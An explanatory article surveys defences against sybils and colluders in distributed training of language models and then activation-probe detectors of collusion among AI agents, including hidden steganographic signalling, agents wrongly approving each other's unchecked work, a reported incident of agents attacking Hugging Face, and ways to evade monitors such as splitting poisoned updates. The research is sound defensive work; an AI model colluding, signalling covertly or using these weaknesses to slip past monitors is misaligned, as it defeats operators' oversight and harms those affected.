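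Fake contributors are much cheaper for an attacker than compromised ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates what an attacker would pay to harm a model with about 3,400 genuine contributors when the server limits the length of updates. Its figures imply that a fake contributor costs \$1 and a compromised one costs \$100.

| Attackers | Cost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 170 compromised (5%) | \$17,000 | 3.0 points |
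| 179 fake (5%) | \$179 | 1.4 points |
| 850 fake (20%) | \$850 | 7.5 points |
| 1,458 fake (30%) | \$1,458 | 17.0 points |

A compromised contributor does more damage than a fake one, but far less per dollar the attacker spends. It is therefore plausible for attackers to make up a high share of contributors where anyone can register, but much less plausible where the server can verify that each contributor is a real customer's phone.

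### SybilWall: training without a server

In decentralised learning, each node trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. No node sees everyone's contributions, so two sybils can avoid comparison by connecting to different honest nodes. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* presents SybilWall, which adapts FoolsGold to this setting.

Each node runs FoolsGold's scoring on the models available to it, with two changes. It always gives its own model full weight, since that model is known to be honest. It also compares its neighbours' models with those of more distant nodes, but averages only the neighbours' models.

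Nodes learn about distant models through gossip. In every round, a node sends each neighbour its own history, which is the sum of all the models it has produced. The neighbour can recover the latest model by subtracting the previous history from the new one. The node also sends one other node's history, chosen at random with probability proportional to $e^{-0.8d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps the history has already travelled. Each extra step makes a history less than half as likely to be chosen. Nodes sign their histories so that a sybil can't alter an honest node's history while passing it on.

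SybilWall adds up whole models, whereas FoolsGold adds up updates. Without a server, other nodes don't know a node's starting weights, so they can't check its update. A sybil could train one poisoned model and claim whatever starting weights make its update look unusual. The drawback of using whole models is that a node's history reflects its neighbours' models as well as its own data.

The main tests used 99 honest nodes with very uneven data and at most eight neighbours each. When honest nodes averaged four links to sybils, SybilWall and FoolsGold withstood label flipping and backdoors, but most other defences failed. With one link on average, SybilWall stopped label flipping, but the backdoor slowly became more effective during training. Between 0.1 and 2 links per node, extra sybils made attacks less successful, because nodes had more matching models to find. Adding the median to SybilWall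 made backdoors less effective but lowered accuracy.

SybilWall can't stop a lone attacker. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each sybil, so all the sybils' models are alike. A click farm with many devices would violate this assumption. The paper describes adding noise to unimportant weights as a likely way around the defence, but its tests didn't include sybils that do this.

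*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) limits attackers' influence without looking for colluding groups. In each round, each node requests models from a few random peers and combines them with a robust rule. The method worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% attackers. SybilWall avoids such requests because they would let a sybil give different histories to different nodes.

### Open training runs for language models

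Several groups have trained large language models over the internet on computers owned by many people. The training text in these runs is mostly public, so there is less reason to hide updates, and a checker can repeat a contributor's work.

Some training runs admit only approved participants, which keeps out sybils but not colluders. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists two such runs, which trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) and Consilience (40 billion weights). Consilience was trained on Psyche, a network developed by Nous Research.

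Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain, lets anyone join and pays contributors for useful updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its checking system, Gauntlet, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. They wanted to stop people from copying someone else's update or registering several times and sending the same one. Gauntlet doesn't compare updates to find such copies. Instead, a validator gives each contributor its own portion of the training data and measures how much the update reduces the model's error on that portion and on random data. It keeps a running score,

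$$\mu\leftarrow\gamma\mu+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\text{gain on assigned data}-\text{gain on random data}),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how slowly the score changes. A contributor who trained on the assigned data should have a positive score. A copied update comes from someone else's data, so its gains on the two are about equal and the score stays near zero.

Gauntlet can therefore check whether a contributor used its assigned data, but not whether two contributors are independent. Someone with two identities could train on the data assigned to both and send the same update twice. Each copy should pass, although comparing them directly would reveal the duplication. Colluders could also do their assigned work and add a backdoor that hardly affects the model's error on ordinary text.

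Gauntlet squares scores before calculating payments, which discourages people from splitting their computers among several identities. One identity with a score of 2 earns twice as much as two identities with scores of 1 earn together. But the 15 highest-scoring contributors all have equal weight in the average, so someone who wants influence rather than money still gains from having more identities.

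The 2026 run used Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion weights. On average, 24.4 contributors sent updates in each round, and the system included updates from 16.9 of them. Over the whole run, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributors. They call this a lower bound because identities can change owners, but that is true only if nobody held several identities at once.

A round included at most 20 contributors, or 190 pairs, so comparing every pair would have been easy. To save bandwidth, each contributor sent only the 64 largest entries from each block of 4,096 in its update. Two contributors who chose positions at random would share about one per block, while exact copies would share all 64, so copying would stand out. But colluders could each send a different part of a poisoned update. The parts would be at right angles to each other but would still add up to the poisoned update.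 Neither paper on Gauntlet describes a test against colluders. The simulations in the 2025 paper compared an ordinary contributor with one that processed twice as much data and one that had fallen behind.

Under Psyche's plan, selected nodes would redo another node's training and compare the results, according to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. Even honest results don't match exactly because of rounding and hardware differences, so the developers were exploring several similarity measures. These include the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap, and the Hamming distance, which counts mismatches. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that Psyche's updates consist only of positions and signs, so both measures would suit them. This check can catch an attacker whose update resembles nobody else's, but it takes extra computation and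 fails if the checker is also a colluder.

The company Pluralis splits the model so that each contributor holds only a few layers. Contributors pass activations forwards and error signals back, and no one sends an update for the whole model. Pluralis' first open run, in 2025, used over 1,700 graphics processors. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes the safeguard there as a "weak form of verification" that checks whether contributors run the right code. *Agora* (2026) reports a later run in which 330 nodes trained a model with 8.6 billion weights for 40 days, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists another run, from September 2026, for a model with 13 billion weights.

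*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger check for this kind of training. Trusted verifiers sit between the stages of the model and keep a running average of the activations and error signals that pass through. They flag a contributor whose signals differ too much from that average, and usually exclude it after five violations. This method doesn't require repeating any work, but every contributor must be honest during an initial period.

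In the main tests, a quarter of the 128 contributors were attackers trying to disrupt training. SENTINEL caught all or nearly all of those who tampered with activations. It missed attackers who flipped the signs of some error signals, but they did little damage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested colluders, meaning attackers who act at the same time. With three attackers among the eight contributors at each stage, the check worked until more than 60% of the attackers, or about 22% of all contributors, acted together. Above this fairly small share, it accused many more honest contributors. The attackers tried to spoil the model rather than plant a backdoor. The verifiers compared each contributor with an average, so the test doesn't show whether SENTINEL could identify which attackers were working together.

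SENTINEL also assumes an honest majority at every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many attackers a system can tolerate if it assigns contributors to stages at random. With 16 stages of 100 contributors each, their formula allows 528 attackers among 1,600 contributors at 95% confidence. With eight contributors per stage, as in the main tests, the formula can't guarantee an honest majority at that confidence, however few attackers there are. The tests avoided this problem by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

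### Fine-tuning with adapters

Contributors can also adapt an existing language model together using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave a weight matrix $W$ fixed and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapters $B$ and $A$ have rank 8, each contributor sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so comparing updates takes 1/256 as much computation.

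If the server combines the products $BA$, it should compare those products too, because colluders could disguise identical changes by using different matrices with the same product. For example, reversing all the signs in both $B$ and $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, but the cosine between each original matrix and its reversed version is −1. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) studies attackers who manipulate the combined parameters in this kind of fine-tuning.

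Fine-tuning on people's preferences makes it harder to tell attackers from honest contributors. *Vision Paper* (2026) compares a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both may push the model in the same direction, and the paper states that no existing method can separate them. It suggests using a few trusted contributors to define a safe range of updates, or checking whether a contributor's preferences match known safe behaviour on harmless prompts. According to the paper, these measures only make attacks harder. The safe range could also exclude the distrustful community, whose members' updates may be as similar to each other as those of colluders.

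## Can the internal states of AI agents reveal that they are colluding?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by exchanging messages and taking actions. They normally don't train while they work, so they send no updates for a server to compare. But whoever runs the models can record their activations, the internal values they compute while processing and generating text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HELIOS, a statistical framework for detecting collusion from activations, and NARCBench, a benchmark for testing such detectors. Of the paper's detectors, the one most similar to the checks on contributors' updates computes the average cosine similarity between the agents' activations.

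### What counts as collusion?

Under one working definition, two or more agents collude if they have all communicated and all take a harmful action. They can communicate directly, through other agents, or by observing one another's actions. The operator decides which actions are harmful.

Some earlier definitions require the colluders to gain at a victim's expense. Rose and colleagues leave out this requirement because language models may not have consistent preferences. The researchers cite a 2026 incident in which agents being tested by OpenAI coordinated attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacks harmed an outside company, and none of the agents lost anything.

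Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the harmful actions. Checking this would require rerunning the episode without the messages, which is often impossible. The working definition therefore leaves causation out, so two agents that communicate and then independently make the same harmful mistake count as colluders.

A detector only has to decide whether any group of agents is colluding. It does not have to identify which group, out of the 11 groups of two or more that four agents can form or the 247 that eight agents can form.

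### Committees of four

NARCBench Core, the main part of the benchmark, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. A major donor to the hospital wants it to go to the patient with the weaker medical case. Two agents receive instructions to argue for that patient on medical grounds and not to mention the donor. They agree on a plan in a private channel, then all four agents discuss the case for three rounds and give their recommendations. Each scenario also has a control run with four honest agents.

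Agents instructed to collude don't always do so, so Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed coordination.

Two further parts, Transfer and Stego, test whether a detector trained on Core works in other settings. Transfer has six other kinds of task, such as a code review in which the author and one reviewer try to get a security flaw approved. Stego has 20 blackjack sessions in which two of the four players secretly pass information through ordinary conversation.

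A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Rose and colleagues recorded each agent's activations at the end of its messages, in five of the model's middle layers, and trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents. The probe learns a direction $d$ in activation space. An agent with activations $z_i$ gets the score $s_i=z_i\cdot d$, and a higher score means that its activations are more like those of the colluders in Core.

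The detectors then combine the four agents into one number for the whole run.

| Statistic | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest of the four scores |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier that uses the scores' variance, range and mean, and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that uses all four agents' activations, placed in order of their scores |
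| Activation Alignment | The average cosine similarity between the agents' activations |

### Activation Alignment

Activation Alignment is the only one of the five that doesn't use the probe. For $n$ agents, it is

$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i,z_j).$$

If $\bar u$ is the average of the agents' activations after scaling each to length 1, this equals

$$S=\frac{n\lVert\bar u\rVert^2-1}{n-1},$$

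so the statistic measures how tightly the whole group bunches together. It doesn't show who is close to whom.

If two of four agents collude, only one of the six pairs contains both colluders, while four contain one colluder and one honest agent. The average similarity across all pairs can therefore fall even when the colluders become more alike, as in this invented example.

| | Everyone honest | Colluders alike and far from the rest | Colluders in different roles | Colluders alike and near the rest |
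|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two colluders | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| The two honest agents | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each mixed pair | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

(All four agents are honest in the first column, where "colluders" means the two that collude in the other columns.) The average is the same whether the colluders are unusually similar or unusually different, and it rises only in the last column. Rose and colleagues therefore describe the signal as a shift in similarity. They explain that agents that pass hidden information process the same text differently from the others, which changes the geometry of the group even if each agent's score looks normal.

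They cite the 2020 FoolsGold paper as earlier work that used cosine similarity to find sybils, and say that they apply such tests to agents' internal representations instead. They don't compare the two methods any further, and they ran no experiment with FoolsGold. The methods also differ in ways other than the data they compare.

| | FoolsGold | Activation Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Updates, which it can add up over many rounds | Activations |
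| Relies on | Each contributor's closest match | The average over all pairs |
| Treats as suspicious | High similarity | A shift from the usual level |
| Produces | A weight for each contributor | One number for the whole group |

FoolsGold's approach would flag the pair at 0.96 in the second and fourth columns of the example. In the third column, it would rate the two honest agents as more suspicious. Activation Alignment would flag the second and third columns but could easily miss the fourth, where the average changes by only 0.01. It also requires a reliable baseline from honest groups doing the same kind of work, because 0.84 is suspicious only if honest groups usually score about 0.90.

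### Results on new tasks

Rose and colleagues mainly report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random collusion run as more suspicious than a random honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On Core, the four statistics that use the probe scored 1.00 with all four language models. Activation Alignment scored between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model.

Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC of a detector applied without retraining, first on Transfer and then on Stego.

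| Model | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Asymmetry Probe | Sorted Concatenation | Activation Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.48, 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84, 0.98 | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56, 0.74 | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.62, 0.77 | 0.72, 0.99 |

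The best statistic for each model reached at least 0.99 on the hidden signalling in Stego, but an operator would have to choose the statistic in advance. Activation Alignment was by far the best choice for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for DeepSeek-R1.

On Transfer, Activation Alignment did worst with three of the four models. Rose and colleagues suspect that different kinds of collusion shift the similarity in different directions. With Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment's AUROC was 0.71 on slanted news stories but 0.28 on a sabotaged software release. Counting the opposite shift as suspicious would turn 0.28 into 0.72, so a detector that checks for a shift in only one direction can do worse than guessing. But the evidence for such reversals is weak, because only four collusion runs and six honest runs of the software task passed the audit. With so few runs, even a useless statistic would typically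 have an AUROC about 0.2 away from 0.5.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method on Transfer, Deception Split, caught only 38% of collusion runs at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. On Stego, Activation Alignment caught all of them at the same false-alarm limit. But Stego has only 20 honest runs, so "1% false alarms" means none in 20. A detector that falsely flags 14% of honest runs on average would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

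Rose and colleagues also gave the Stego transcripts to language models acting as monitors. Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 collusion runs without guidance and three when told what kind of cheating to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run, honest or not, without guidance. When told what to look for, it caught 19 of the 20 but also flagged nine honest runs, and when also given examples of the cheating, it made no mistakes. When the examples came from Core instead, like the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 with no false alarms. This last test is the fairest comparison with the probes, which did much better.

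The number of agents mattered less on Stego than one might expect. Activation Alignment still scored 1.00 when only two of eight Qwen agents colluded, although those two formed just one of the 28 pairs. Many of the other pairs must therefore have changed, perhaps the 12 that combine a colluder with an honest agent.

### Why is no statistic always best?

If a monitor knew exactly how activations are distributed in honest and in colluding groups, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give it the best possible test. The monitor would compute how many times more likely the observed values are under collusion than under honesty, and raise an alarm when this ratio is large. In practice, the monitor doesn't know who is colluding, how many colluders there are or how much their scores will rise. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in all these cases and think there probably isn't one.

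They show that two of their statistics each follow from picking the most likely explanation within a simple model, but under different assumptions. Peak Suspicion assumes that the monitor knows the normal level of the scores and that one colluder stands out. Deception Split assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude and that the normal level is unknown.

For example, if honest scores were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a 1% false alarm rate would require thresholds of about 2.8 for Peak Suspicion and 2.9 for Deception Split.

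| Run | Scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colluder stands out | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 (alarm) | 2 |
| Two colluders, on a topic that lowers all scores by 1 | 2, 2, −1, −1 | 2 | 3 (alarm) |
| Everyone honest, on a topic that raises all scores by 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 (false alarm) | 0 |

Peak Suspicion is better at finding a single conspicuous agent, but a new topic can make it less reliable. Deception Split is not changed by anything that affects all agents equally.

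Timing creates the same problem. If colluders act rarely but conspicuously, the monitor should look at each agent's highest score over time. If they always collude but leave only a faint trace, it should add up the scores. HELIOS includes a way to accumulate evidence without fixing the number of rounds beforehand. In each round, the monitor computes a factor that averages at most 1 when nobody is colluding, and multiplies all the factors so far. In an honest run, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If every round of a colluding run gives a factor of 3, the product passes 100 and triggers the alarm in round five. Rose and colleagues haven't yet tested this on agents.

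### Collusion without instructions

In NARCBench, a prompt tells the colluders to collude. To test the detectors on collusion that nobody had asked for, Rose and colleagues copied a set-up by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents must check each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault stops the agents from sending enough of their work for a proper check, but they sometimes approve it anyway. At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those rounds contained any open reasoning about colluding.

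| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.728 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.638 |
| Deception Split | 0.512 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.495 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.490 |

The three statistics that use only the probe's scores did no better than guessing. Activation Alignment did somewhat better, and with 480 rounds this is unlikely to be luck. Two agents form only one pair, so this statistic is the cosine between their activations, with no averaging over pairs.

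It is less clear whether the result shows collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have shown poor judgement. They also counted a round as collusive even if only one agent wrongly approved the other's work, although their definition of collusion requires at least two agents to act harmfully. Two agents that both write approvals may also have similar activations because they are writing similar text.

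Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate part of the Hugging Face incident with a different model. Activation Alignment scored 0.709, but only four agents in 1,152 runs did what the detectors were supposed to find, so the score means very little.

### AcMAS compares each agent with a normal one

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents AcMAS, a system for agents that an outsider has compromised through hidden instructions, manipulated tools or false memories. The agents needn't have agreed on anything with each other.

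AcMAS first averages the activations of agents in known honest runs, after scaling each to length 1. The average, $\mu$, is a prototype of normal behaviour. An agent with activations $h$ then gets the score

$$\delta=1-\frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

and AcMAS flags it if $\delta$ is above a threshold, 0.12 in the experiments. It then pushes the flagged agent's activations back towards the prototype and has the agent write its response again, instead of excluding it.

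Xu and colleagues report that compromised agents' activations are closer to each other than to those of normal agents, because the agents influence one another through their messages. FoolsGold is based on a similar idea, but AcMAS doesn't use the similarity between agents for detection and compares each agent only with the prototype. Resembling each other therefore doesn't help compromised agents evade detection, and a lone one is as easy to catch as a group. However, AcMAS can't tell whether two flagged agents are working together.

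AcMAS reached an AUROC of at least 0.975 in all five attack scenarios, and about 50 honest examples were enough to build a good prototype. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal agents. At a 5% rate, a system of 80 honest agents would produce about four false alarms each time AcMAS checked them.

### Agents who receive the instruction and refuse

In both studies, only the agents that the detectors had to catch had received a malicious instruction or other tampered input. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, published in November, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set out to distinguish receiving the instruction from following it.

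They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, and added several kinds of agent that resemble colluders but don't collude. The most important are refusers. These agents get exactly the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along, and they then refuse in the private channel. Other agents coordinate privately for an honest purpose, or openly say they prefer the option the colluders want.

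Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own data using Rose and colleagues' method. It did no better than guessing at telling colluding agents from refusers (AUROC 0.46), because it had learned to recognise agents with a secret instruction. Against all the honest groups, it caught 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The AcMAS code isn't public, so they rebuilt its detection step from the description. Their version flagged the following shares of agents.

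| Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Honest agents who coordinate in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

Its AUROC was 0.930 for distinguishing colluders from ordinary honest agents but only 0.568 for distinguishing them from refusers. An operator may well want to know that someone has planted a malicious instruction, even if the agent ignored it. But AcMAS also alters the activations of the agents it flags, so it would interfere with agents that had already refused to collude.

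Mohsin and Rahman trained a new probe to separate colluders from refusers, the other look-alikes and ordinary honest agents. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and its AUROC against refusers was 1.00. However, the colluders' and refusers' prompts still differed by the sentence about refusing. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

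Part of this fall could have occurred because the probe wasn't trained on this kind of input. The same test on a code-review task and on two other models gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80, so somewhat more of the signal survived there. But another comparison supports the same interpretation as the fall. In some runs, the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the assigned option. The probe still flagged 59% of those runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the colluders acted. A live version of the alarm usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

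Rose and colleagues tried to rule out a related error by training a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. The probe failed, which shows that their method doesn't find differences where there are none. But none of the honest agents had the instruction, so this test can't show whether the main probe responds to the instruction or to the decision.

### Votes and public arguments

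Mohsin and Rahman found that a test can also make a detector look too good if it examines runs after the vote or leaves out failed attempts. After the vote, a monitor may only be detecting the result. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion, but before the vote it had no votes to check. They therefore scored every attempt before the vote, including the 588 out of 1,000 that failed.

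They say that NARCBench's Core has this flaw. The November version of that paper is inconsistent about which activations Core uses. One appendix describes activations from the three discussion rounds, before the vote, while another refers to those from the final recommendation. Transfer and Stego use the final round.

A comparison with text monitors can also mislead. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the assigned option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that received as input the option every agent had supported in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even a good text monitor can fail on such runs, because most of the evidence is missing from the public messages.

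### Can a probe detect the decision itself?

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain anything about the agent's own choice. They gave every agent the collusion instruction but added that following it was optional. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate these two groups can't rely on the instruction, because both groups received it.

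The table compares this "decision probe" with the two others. The first three rows give AUROCs.

| | Published method | Trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, without the instruction and private messages | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: joined against refused | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 45% |

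The decision probe kept more of its signal when the instruction was gone, so the activations seem to reflect the choice. It is much weaker as an alarm. It caught only 19% of attempts at first, and 45% after Mohsin and Rahman added more kinds of honest agent to its training data. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents who coordinate in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement with others rather than bad intent. Training it on more agents who had joined the collusion didn't help.

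The much higher figure in the last row, 86%, comes mainly from recognising the instruction. That would still be useful if the operator can't see the instruction, for instance because an attacker has inserted it into a document that the agent reads.

To name the colluders without knowing how many there are, Mohsin and Rahman adapted two scan statistics, which are methods for finding an unusual subset among many units. In one of them, the monitor computes for every possible group $C$ of suspects

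$$\frac{\bar s_C-\bar s_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/|\text{rest}|}},$$

where $\bar s_C$ and $\bar s_{\text{rest}}$ are the average scores of the suspects and of everyone else. It then accuses the group with the highest value. With two suspects among four agents, the denominator is 1 and the formula is exactly Deception Split. For a given size, the best group always consists of the highest-scoring agents, so a group of eight requires only seven comparisons instead of hundreds. The method named the colluders almost perfectly, but since it used the probe trained with refusers, it was mostly naming the agents who held the instruction.

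### A goal trained into the weights

An agent may also have a hidden goal without any instruction in its prompt. Mohsin and Rahman created such agents by fine-tuning low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. They trained one adapter on the replies of colluders who had followed their instruction, with that instruction removed from the context, and a control adapter on the replies of honest agents who had coordinated in private. All the agents then received the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios.

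The training worked in a pilot, where agents with the colluders' adapter voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time and agents with the control adapter never did. The probe trained with refusers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. No prompt mentioned collusion, so these probes can't only be detecting the words of an instruction. On messages that agents wrote before any colluder had argued publicly for the option, the AUROCs were still 0.991 and 0.891.

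The thresholds carried over badly. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the probe trained with refusers flagged every run with the colluders' adapter, but also 21% of runs with the control adapter and 28% with the unmodified model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs it should have caught. Rose and colleagues describe a similar weakness in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (Das, Ponde and colleagues, 2026). In that study, probes still ranked colluders well when the agents knew about the monitoring, but a fixed threshold could miss many more of them.

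The probes might have detected some trace of the colluders' replies in the adapter other than the goal, such as a style of arguing. The control adapter wouldn't share that trace. Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly respond to a collusive goal that the agent holds and hasn't refused, whether it comes from a prompt or from the weights. As evidence, they report that successful collusion fell from 41% to 26% when they removed the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the agents were writing. Removing a random direction didn't lower it. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude.

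### Would Activation Alignment pass these tests?

Nobody has reported testing Activation Alignment against refusers. Mohsin and Rahman compared several ways of scoring a group, but all of them start from a probe's scores for individual agents.

There is good reason to suspect that it also responds to the instruction. In NARCBench's control runs, all four agents have honest prompts, while in its collusion runs, two of the four have prompts about a secret plan. This difference alone could shift the average similarity, even if those two agents refused to collude. The rebuilt AcMAS is the most similar method that has been tested on agents that refused. It too applies cosine similarity to whole activation vectors, and it barely distinguished refusers from colluders. But it measures each agent's distance from a fixed prototype, so its failure doesn't prove that a comparison between agents would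 fail.

A fair test would give the same instruction to the same number of agents in every run and, before any vote, compare groups in which those agents joined the collusion with groups in which they refused. Even then, two agents may resemble each other because both refused or because both agreed on a plan. Until someone runs such a test, the AUROC of 0.638 on the agents who checked each other's work is the result least open to this objection, because neither agent had been told to collude.

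## Does the logic of similarity checks carry over to AI agents?

FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspicious because honest contributors train on different private data. Agents that work together often run on copies of the same model, so they may act alike without colluding.

| | Contributors to a training run | AI agents at work |
|---|---|---|
| Why honest parties differ | Each trains on its own private data | Roles, inputs and random sampling differ, but the model may be the same |
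| What the monitor sees | Each party's update, unless encryption hides it | Messages and actions, plus activations if the operator runs the models itself |
| Whether it can cap a party's influence | Yes, by shortening updates or giving them less weight | Yes for votes; a single harmful action has to be blocked |
| How much history it has | Up to thousands of rounds, if contributors return | Often one task, but the operator can rerun the model |

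A server can act on a weak suspicion, because briefly reducing an honest contributor's influence by mistake does little harm. An operator can likewise give less weight to a suspected agent's votes, but this doesn't limit the damage if the agent takes an action such as deleting a database.

The last row shows an advantage for whoever monitors AI agents. An operator can give a model the same input a hundred times and see what it does without a partner to collude with, whereas a server can't find out what a hospital would have sent if it weren't colluding.

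### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Now suppose they actually agree on 90%. Error consistency, a common correction for chance, is the share of the possible extra agreement that they reach:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.44.$$

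Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Independent agents score 0, and agents that always agree score 1.

With these figures, both agents are wrong on 5% of the questions, five times as many as chance would produce. Agents can produce this overlap without colluding. Suppose both know the answers to the same 80% of the questions and toss separate coins for the other 20%. Each is then right 90% of the time, they agree on 90% of the questions, and $\kappa$ is again 0.44. Their errors overlap this much only because they have the same gap in their knowledge, and models trained on similar text are likely to have similar gaps.

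When there are more than two options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that counts them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its top choice. For example, if two models answer four-option questions with complete confidence, get the same half right, and give different wrong answers on the other half, their error consistency is 1 but their CAPA is 0.25.

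### How alike are independent models?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. One older pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, so a monitor looking for copies would have flagged it, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

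Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80% of the errors on a question go to one option and 10% to each of two others, two models that err independently agree 66% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimated from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the chance-corrected agreement was still around 0.14. (This figure isn't comparable with the 60%, because it also takes in questions that only one of the two models got wrong.)

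Some of the strongest models are much more alike than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two equally accurate agents choosing between two options, this correlation equals $\kappa$, so the suspicious-looking 0.44 in the example is lower than the average for these models from three competing companies.

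Copies of one model can be closer still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for agents on different models. If $n$ agents have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth only 1.4 independent forecasters.

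The experiment also included agents instructed to bet against the truth. Their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest agents, so these attackers stood out from a tight group of honest agents, which is the reverse of the pattern FoolsGold is designed to detect.

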